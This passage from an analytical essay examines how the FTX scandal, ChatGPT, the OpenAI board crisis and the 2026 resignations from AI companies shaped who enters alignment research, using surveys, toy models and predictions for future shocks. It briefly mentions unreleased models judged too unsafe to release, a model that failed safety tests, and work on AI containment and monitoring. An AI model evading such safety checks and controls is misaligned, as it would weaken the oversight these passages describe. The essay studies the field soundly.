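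The months before FTX collapsed are also a poor baseline, because the Future Fund was spending quickly and a bestselling book had just brought effective altruism a lot of publicity. Interest would probably have fallen somewhat from that level even if FTX had survived.

### What effective altruists said

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, was already running its 2022 survey of people in the movement when FTX failed. In December it added questions about the crisis, and 1,312 people answered them.

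| Response to the crisis | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Concerned about the movement's central organisations | 58% |
| Concerned about the community and its norms | 55% |
| Concerned about the leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| Concerned about the movement's principles or philosophy | 25% |
| Less likely to associate with the movement publicly | 38% |
| Had lost substantial trust in its public figures or leaders | 31% |

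More people wanted to distance themselves publicly than doubted the ideas. An association effect would produce this pattern, but people who had lost faith in the organisations might also avoid the name for reasons unrelated to others' opinions.

On a ten-point scale, respondents' average satisfaction with the effective altruism community was about half a point lower than they remembered it being before the FTX crisis. Among the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% had become less satisfied, 53% had not changed and 4% had become more satisfied, according to figures in the comments on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*. Half a point matters more than it would if respondents used the whole scale, because people who stay in a voluntary community rarely rate it below 7.

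Survey respondents who gave high priority to long-term causes, which included risks from AI, were less concerned about the FTX crisis and less likely to say they would distance themselves. Those who cared most about global poverty and mental health reacted more strongly. If this pattern carried over to career choices, alignment research would have lost fewer recruits because of the crisis than the rest of the movement did. Women and non-binary respondents were more worried than men about the community's norms, but the survey found no gender difference in willingness to be associated with the community.

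The survey's main weakness is that people who left the movement in disgust had little reason to answer. Refusal was less of a problem among those who remained, since about 80% of the people asked to take the extra section agreed, compared with 83% who had agreed to other optional questions before the crisis. The survey also over-represented highly engaged members, as most surveys of this community do.

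The same team asked again a year later, between December 2023 and January 2024, and 398 people responded. Satisfaction was slightly lower still, at 6.77 compared with 6.99 just after the collapse. The team also asked about behaviour this time, and found that 31% had stopped using the name "effective altruism" while continuing to promote its projects or ideas, but only 4% had stopped working on such projects altogether. The 4% is a minimum, because the survey again missed people who had left.

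### What outsiders noticed

Few people outside the effective altruism movement connected it with FTX. Rethink Priorities surveyed American university students between November 2022 and February 2023 and found 233 who had come across effective altruism. Only 13 of them (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the movement was or where they had heard of it. Among members of the general public who knew of effective altruism, about 1% mentioned FTX.

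These questions were a weak test of stigma. A student who knew about the fraud and thought worse of effective altruism could still truthfully answer that they had first heard of the movement from a friend. The students also answered before Bankman-Fried's trial put the story back in the news. The few members of the public who knew about both the fraud and effective altruism had much less favourable attitudes than those who knew only about effective altruism, though the estimate is very uncertain.

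A bigger gap is that nobody surveyed the people alignment research most wanted to recruit. A reader of *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* asked about machine-learning researchers, technology workers in the San Francisco area and academics at top universities, and suspected that they thought worse of effective altruism than its members or the public did. The organisers knew of no plans to survey them. These people were more likely to have heard of both FTX and effective altruism, and their opinions mattered more, because a doctoral supervisor in machine learning can discourage a student who has never heard of FTX.

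### ChatGPT arrived nineteen days later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the same month FTX collapsed. Within months, AI was front-page news, governments were discussing its dangers, and students who had never thought about alignment were reading about it. Comparing recruitment before and after that month therefore combines the effects of two opposite influences, so growth in 2023 can't show that FTX's collapse did no harm.

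Effective altruism itself grew more slowly or shrank. New pledges to donate a share of income through the movement's main pledge organisation fell by about 70% in 2023. The movement's newsletter went from gaining almost 300 subscribers a month to losing about 150. But listening time for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that directs many people towards work on AI, was projected to grow by 15–20% in 2023, after growing by about 40% the year before (*Estimating EA Growth Rates*). The difference may be partly because a pledge costs money while the podcast is free, and partly because the podcast covered AI.

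*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 14 technical organisations founded in 2022, ten in 2023 and 15 in 2024, which gives a rough view of alignment research over the same years. The dip in 2023 would fit with founders having lost their most likely funder. However, the numbers are small, and the list probably misses groups that closed early, including any that failed because FTX's money never came. The ten from 2023 also include the largest, the British government's institute with about 50 technical staff, which is unlikely to have been founded without the alarm that followed ChatGPT.

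Comparing three groups could separate the effects of FTX's collapse from those of ChatGPT's release. The collapse hurt charities that recruited from effective altruism for global health work, and ChatGPT helped them little. University machine-learning groups that worked on safety without links to the movement benefited from ChatGPT and were largely unaffected by FTX. Alignment organisations close to the movement were affected by both. If applications fell by 20% in the first group and rose by 60% in the second, and the two effects multiply, applications to the third should rise by 28% (0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28). Someone who looked only at the third group would see growth and miss the 20% reduction caused by FTX.

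These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have collected the real ones. The comparison would also need to account for people who switched causes. If effective altruists moved from global health to AI because of ChatGPT, applications in global health would have fallen even without the FTX scandal, and the comparison would overstate the harm it did.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, and many commentators described the affair as a failed attempt by the movement to control a leading AI company.

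The follow-up survey of effective altruists began less than four weeks after the OpenAI crisis, while it was still fresh in respondents' minds. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the community, about 4% called the crisis a very important reason, compared with 13% for FTX. People already in the movement evidently found it much less troubling than the FTX fraud. An engineer at an AI company who had just seen colleagues' jobs and shares threatened might have judged it differently.

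No single set of application data covers the months both before and after the crisis. MATS's published counts begin with the summer 2024 programme. The number of new organisations rose the following year, but this is only weak evidence against a large deterrent effect. The crisis may have affected where people worked more than whether they entered the field. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's main alignment team, left the company, and Leike joined Anthropic to do similar research. A newcomer who chose Anthropic over OpenAI for the same reasons would not change the size of the field.

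### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would focus on security risks and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Ministers chose the new name in this case, whereas AI researchers in the 1990s had renamed their own work to protect themselves. The word "safety" had gained political opponents, who associated it with censorship and heavy regulation. Staff worked under the new name whether or not they shared that view.

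The British name change seems to have affected vocabulary more than entry into the field. The institute kept its abbreviation, AISI, and the 2025 count lists about 50 technical and 25 non-technical staff under the new name. It was still taking on MATS fellows in summer 2026. The same count lists about ten people at the American centre, all classed as non-technical, which is too few to say much about recruitment.

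A name can still affect who applies. The word "security" may appeal to people from cybersecurity and defence and put off people who want to study unfair treatment by algorithms. This is a guess, because neither government has published figures on applicants' backgrounds before and after the change.

Other organisations have moved in the same direction without being told to. MATS, for example, changed its full name from "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" to "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security". The change could be an attempt to sound more acceptable, but the new name also describes the programme more accurately, since its projects have become less theoretical.

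### From effective altruism to machine learning

Recruitment seems to have shifted towards mainstream machine learning. Kidd describes a pivot at MATS from theoretical to empirical research, and would bet that fellows now spend much more time running experiments, and less time reading about long-term AI safety strategy, than three years earlier. He considers this good. For applicants to the empirical track in 2026, MATS based half of the score on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills.

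One of Kidd's critics, who has long experience of assessing grants in the field, thinks the quality of the typical fellow has fallen steadily. He argues that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival by the end of a programme. Kidd disagrees and says that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, have consistently risen. The ratings in MATS's later analysis support neither of them, averaging between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of the four programmes from summer 2024 to winter 2026. But the mentors had changed too and increasingly wanted people who could carry out experiments, so stable ratings may hide a change in what they were rating.

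The two men mostly disagree about what a good alignment researcher is. Someone who joins because the problems are interesting and the pay is good may produce excellent experiments, but the critic fears that they will work on whatever is easiest to publish or most useful to their employer. Nobody has followed the two kinds of recruit long enough to compare their work.

The older network still exists. MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped an applicant more than any other kind. It also scores applicants on their understanding of how research might reduce risks from AI. Both favour people who already know the community, however they describe themselves.

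Growth in the field could explain much of the shift, even without stigma. Suppose 60 people a year used to enter through effective altruism and 30 by other routes. If ChatGPT raises the number entering by other routes to 120, and the number entering through effective altruism is still 60, the movement's share of entrants falls from two-thirds to one-third.

The research itself also changed. Before large language models, researchers had few systems on which to test ideas about alignment, so the work attracted people who enjoyed abstract argument and already believed in the problem. Now a student with ordinary machine-learning skills can run a useful experiment on an existing model within a few weeks. This change would have brought in people from computer science departments even without Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX.

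Pay probably adds to the effect. As in the choice model, it would attract people with less interest in the subject, which is close to what Kidd's critic says he sees. Stigma may mainly change what people call themselves, since many respondents to the follow-up survey had stopped using the movement's name. Some of the apparent move away from the movement may therefore be the same kind of people describing themselves differently.

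Growth and pay seem to be larger causes than stigma, but this judgement rests on timing and a few surveys of people who stayed. MATS could make a better one from its application records. It has taken open applications since summer 2022, just before FTX failed, and asks applicants about previous involvement in AI safety, including courses and research programmes. If the number of applicants who came through effective altruism fell in 2023 and then recovered, the scandal probably put some people off for a while. If their number kept rising and only their share fell, other applicants' numbers grew faster.

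## How distrust of AI companies could change who does alignment research

FTX's collapse damaged the reputation of effective altruism, a movement that many alignment researchers belonged to. In autumn 2026, critics turned their attention to the companies that employ some of these researchers. Researchers can escape the stigma of an employer by doing the same work elsewhere, if another organization has a place for them.

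### The resignations and statements of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In a post reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that the post soon had more than 115 million views. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep.

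Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what the staff believed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Until then, critics had mostly spared Anthropic and targeted OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) notes. A worried researcher at OpenAI could therefore move to Anthropic, as Jan Leike did in 2024, but after September that looked less like a solution.

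Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. Three days after Coxon's post, he explained why in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Far more of the worried staff stayed. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic.

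In early October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned too. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care, and that AI companies should learn from the layers of backup in nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

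OpenAI also parted with three alignment and safety researchers around that time, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, objected that the company had not explained what kind of information justified such a damaging step. Both statements appear in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

On 8 October the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026). On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself. According to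 Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center also objects that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that investors still put more than $81 billion into Anthropic's first sale of shares, the most any company has raised in one. Five days after the sale, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many staff at both companies doubted the companies could ever safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

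A student who turns down a company job after reading all this may be responding to useful information. Coxon gave up money to leave, which makes his account more believable, and Hubinger confirmed the most alarming part of it while still working there. Some of Robinson's readers were more suspicious, commenting online that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they had sold.

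An association effect is more likely among students whose teachers have taken a side. The November signatories include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Stephen Casper of Harvard and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. A student who hopes for a reference from a signatory might hesitate to apply to Anthropic, even if the professor wouldn't mind. But all three professors still do AI safety research, so their students have little reason to avoid the field.

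MATS's published application counts end with summer 2026, which is too early to show how newcomers reacted. The companies would be the first to see an effect, in the share of candidates who decline their offers. Resignations are a worse measure because employees often wait for their shares to vest, so a jump in departures in January might reflect decisions people made in September.

### Should worried staff leave?

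Bengio argues that the companies' safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. The November statement implies that if respected safety researchers make a company look safer than it is, they help it attract money and more staff.

The usual reply is that someone else would do the job. Benton describes safety researchers who fear that if they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* applies the same reasoning to companies, where stopping means giving up the lead to whoever worries least. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Coxon said Anthropic itself believes that "no one else will act responsibly", so it must build the technology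 despite the risk.

Both sides have a stake in this. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal, and company staff have high pay and shares to lose. Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public.

The case for withdrawing talent from AI companies is stronger for people who build the models than for people who test them. Coxon's pretraining research helped make models more capable. If he is hard to replace, his departure slows Anthropic slightly without shrinking its safety teams. Benton and Robinson worked on safety, so their departures did little to slow their companies directly and may have weakened the checks on them.

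The effect of distrust on a safety team also depends on how the company chooses recruits. Suppose it has 20 safety posts and 100 equally qualified applicants, half of whom are deeply worried about AI. If it chooses at random, about ten recruits will be worried. Now suppose distrust keeps 40 of the 50 worried people from applying. Random choice would then yield only about three worried recruits on average (20 × 10/60 = 3.3), but a company that looks for worried people could still hire all ten who applied. The team has 20 members in every case, so counting them would not show the effect of distrust.

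The people known to have left the behaviour genetics association after Glayde Whitney's speech were his critics, which gives some support to the case for staying. But the experiments on immoral work suggest that people who worry less won't necessarily behave worse.

Staying helps only if worried people can influence the company. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but the team reportedly got 1–2% (Tech Brew). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks. Yet in autumn 2026 OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's own safety tests, a decision that depended on someone running those tests and reporting the failure.

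People who leave can have influence too. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post, although company heads were calling for a slowdown in the same days.

However, researchers who leave an AI company don't always leave the AI race. Former OpenAI safety researchers founded Anthropic, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* points out, and it became OpenAI's biggest competitor. The November statement singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as safe, so a student might respond by joining a rival that promises less about safety, which neither side of the dispute would want.

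### If ten people refuse company jobs

Suppose ten people who would have joined alignment teams at AI companies now refuse to, and outside organisations such as non-profits and universities have four free places. Four of the ten go there instead, and the other six don't enter the field. With ten free places, the shock would change only where people work. In practice, these organisations already get many more applicants than they can take, so the four may take places that would have gone to four other people, who then don't enter the field.

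Researchers can do more useful work at a company than outside because company staff can study unreleased models and use far more computing power. Suppose each of the ten who refused would do 1 unit of useful work at a company but only 0.5 outside. Without the refusals, they would have done 10 units in total. If the companies refill the posts, suppose each replacement does 0.7 units because they are less able or less concerned about the dangers.

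| Free places outside | People who move | People lost | Work if company posts stay empty | Work if companies refill them | Work if they refill them and outsiders have equal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |

With four outside places and refilled posts, the refusals reduce the field's work by 10%. With equal access, they increase it by 10%, even with no extra places. The quality of the replacements matters even more. If outside work is worth 0.5, the refusals reduce the total when each replacement does less than 0.8 units of work and increase it when each does more.

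Bengio would probably dispute the value of company work. If safety research at AI companies mainly helps them ship the next model, it might be worth nothing, and any researcher's move outside would be a gain. Outside work could also be worth more than 0.5, because regulators and the public may find an independent assessment easier to believe.

LawZero could provide some of the research jobs outside AI companies. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its attempt to build AI that is safe by design. At an assumed cost of $500,000 per researcher per year, $200 million would employ 80 people for five years, almost as many as the 90 full-time safety staff that a 2025 count found at the companies. The real number will be lower, because the project must also pay for computing power. Critics of Bengio's approach argue that matching the most advanced AI systems costs so much that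 his system may arrive too late to matter.

The researchers who leave AI companies because of distrust will probably be those who can afford to. Someone with savings or vested shares can accept a non-profit's salary more easily than someone with student debt or a visa that depends on a company job. Distrust could therefore give outside organizations wealthier and more senior staff, while the companies keep worried researchers who can't easily leave.

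### Pay, short training and automated research

Alignment research pays more than most of the fields that suffered earlier shocks. A company can offset distrust by raising pay, and Anthropic's shares now have a public market price. But higher pay also attracts people who care less about the subject, as in the choice model. If distrust and pay both keep rising, company teams could stay the same size while the share of their members who are worried about AI falls.

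Training for alignment research is short, so a drop in interest should appear at the next fellowship round and could reverse just as quickly. Losing supervisors would do more lasting damage than losing applicants. MATS has more applicants than it needs to fill its places, but at its summer 2026 ratio of 120 fellows to 100 mentors, losing 20 mentors would remove about 24 fellowships per programme.

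The companies are also trying to build AI that does AI research, which makes access to models and computing power more important. In the example with four outside places, if automation lowers the value of outside work from 0.5 to 0.1 times that of company work, each replacement must do 0.96 units instead of 0.8 for the refusals to do no harm.

Automation could reduce junior hiring even without stigma, because AI agents can take over experiments that a new researcher would have done. Data on job offers would help separate the two causes, since automation would reduce the number of offers a company makes, while distrust would increase the share that people turn down.

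### Four possible shocks

The table gives the likely effects of four shocks if they happened in the next few years, while pay is high and training is short. The predictions rest on historical cases that are only partly comparable.

| Shock | Number of newcomers | Composition | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI disaster | Applications rise within a year; entry rises only if funders add places | More people from security and engineering; fewer willing to join the company responsible | Monitoring, containment and investigation of accidents |
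| Exposed fraud in safety research | Little change overall; fewer people on the affected topic | Fewer juniors from the disgraced group; more people who like checking results | Neighbouring topics and repeats of earlier experiments |
| A political backlash | Fewer in government and universities; little change elsewhere | A larger share at companies and privately funded non-profits | Similar work under new names; some disputed subjects disappear |
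| Alignment methods shown not to work | Far fewer using the failed methods; a smaller fall overall | Fewer people attracted by easy publications; more from rival approaches | Other methods, containment and ways to slow AI development |

### After an AI disaster

The closest precedent for an AI disaster is the anthrax letters of 2001. Biodefence research grew after them because Congress saw it as protection. Alignment research should grow for the same reason if an AI system kills many people or shuts down essential services. But the new interest might fade, as interest in public health did after COVID-19, unless funders create permanent posts.

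Biodefence is a poor comparison if a safety team had approved the AI system, because the public might then see alignment researchers as part of the cause. Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger's death would be a better comparison. Congress also funded biodefence, whereas some alignment researchers would be working for the company under investigation.

The prediction would be wrong if fellowship applications fell in the first summer after the disaster, or grew more slowly than applications to machine-learning programmes unrelated to safety. Web searches and news coverage would not be enough to confirm it, since people can read about a danger without wanting to work on it.

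### After fraud in safety research

If a respected group turned out to have invented its safety test results, the retraction studies suggest that the damage would be mostly limited to its area of research. Alignment researchers can change topic within weeks, so most of those in the affected area would probably move to a neighbouring subject. Some would start checking other people's results, as psychologists did after 2011.

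Alignment research is a much smaller field than biomedicine, so fraud at one of its largest organisations could affect people's opinion of all of it, which a single biomedical retraction could not do for biomedicine. Researchers can repeat many safety experiments on openly available models to check quickly whether related results are true. They cannot do this for unreleased models, so distrust should fall most heavily on results that only a company can check.

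To test this, researchers could compare the number of new papers on the affected topic with the number on similar alignment topics over two years. If the affected topic did not shrink, or if applications to the whole field fell just as much, the damage was not local. Researchers should also compare citations of results that outsiders can repeat with citations of results that outsiders cannot. If both lost citations equally, that would suggest readers were avoiding the topic because of its reputation rather than judging which findings they could trust.

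### After a political backlash

A backlash could start with the public or with politicians. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) mentions American anger over data centres, power bills and jobs, which might make any work on AI unpopular. Politicians might instead attack safety research as a cover for censorship or heavy regulation. The experience of virologists, and of the scientists whose NIH grants came under attack in 2003, suggests that agencies would then delay grants and researchers would reword proposals or drop topics.

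Alignment research depends less on government, because public bodies and universities employed only about 30% of its technical staff in 2025 and private donors support some of the university groups. A public backlash against AI jobs in general would hurt AI companies more than public bodies and universities, so the prediction in the table applies mainly to an attack on safety research.

Regulation also differs between the two fields. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen retells recent AI incidents as if viruses had escaped from rival laboratories. She points out that institutions and governments already regulate real virology at several levels, so officials can tighten existing rules. New rules for AI might require companies to run more safety tests, which would create alignment jobs.

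The prediction would be wrong if publicly funded groups kept as many applicants and places as privately funded ones. Researchers testing this would have to classify projects by the work people do, because relabelled projects would distort a count based on the words "AI safety".

### If alignment methods fail

If experiments showed convincingly that the main alignment methods stop working on more capable models, students would be right to avoid those methods. This would be a learning effect, which doesn't require stigma. The closest precedent is expert systems, which lost customers because of real faults while other approaches to AI survived.

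Businesses could manage without expert systems, but a company that sells powerful AI still needs a way to control it. If some alignment methods failed, the remaining research would become more important as well as less promising, so total entry into the field should fall less than entry into those methods. Some of the bad news is also already public. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, yet he still works there. Coxon told Time, in a passage Bengio quotes, that colleagues had accepted the race in an "atmosphere of almost resignation" and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

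If no other method looked promising, many would-be researchers might campaign for a slowdown instead. Applications would fall for technical work and rise for policy work. Anyone counting only alignment researchers would mistake this shift for a loss of interest in the problem.

The prediction would be wrong if newcomers kept choosing the failed methods for another two years, or if technical applications fell equally for every method. Fellowships can make this test possible by recording now, before any method fails, which method each applicant wants to work on.
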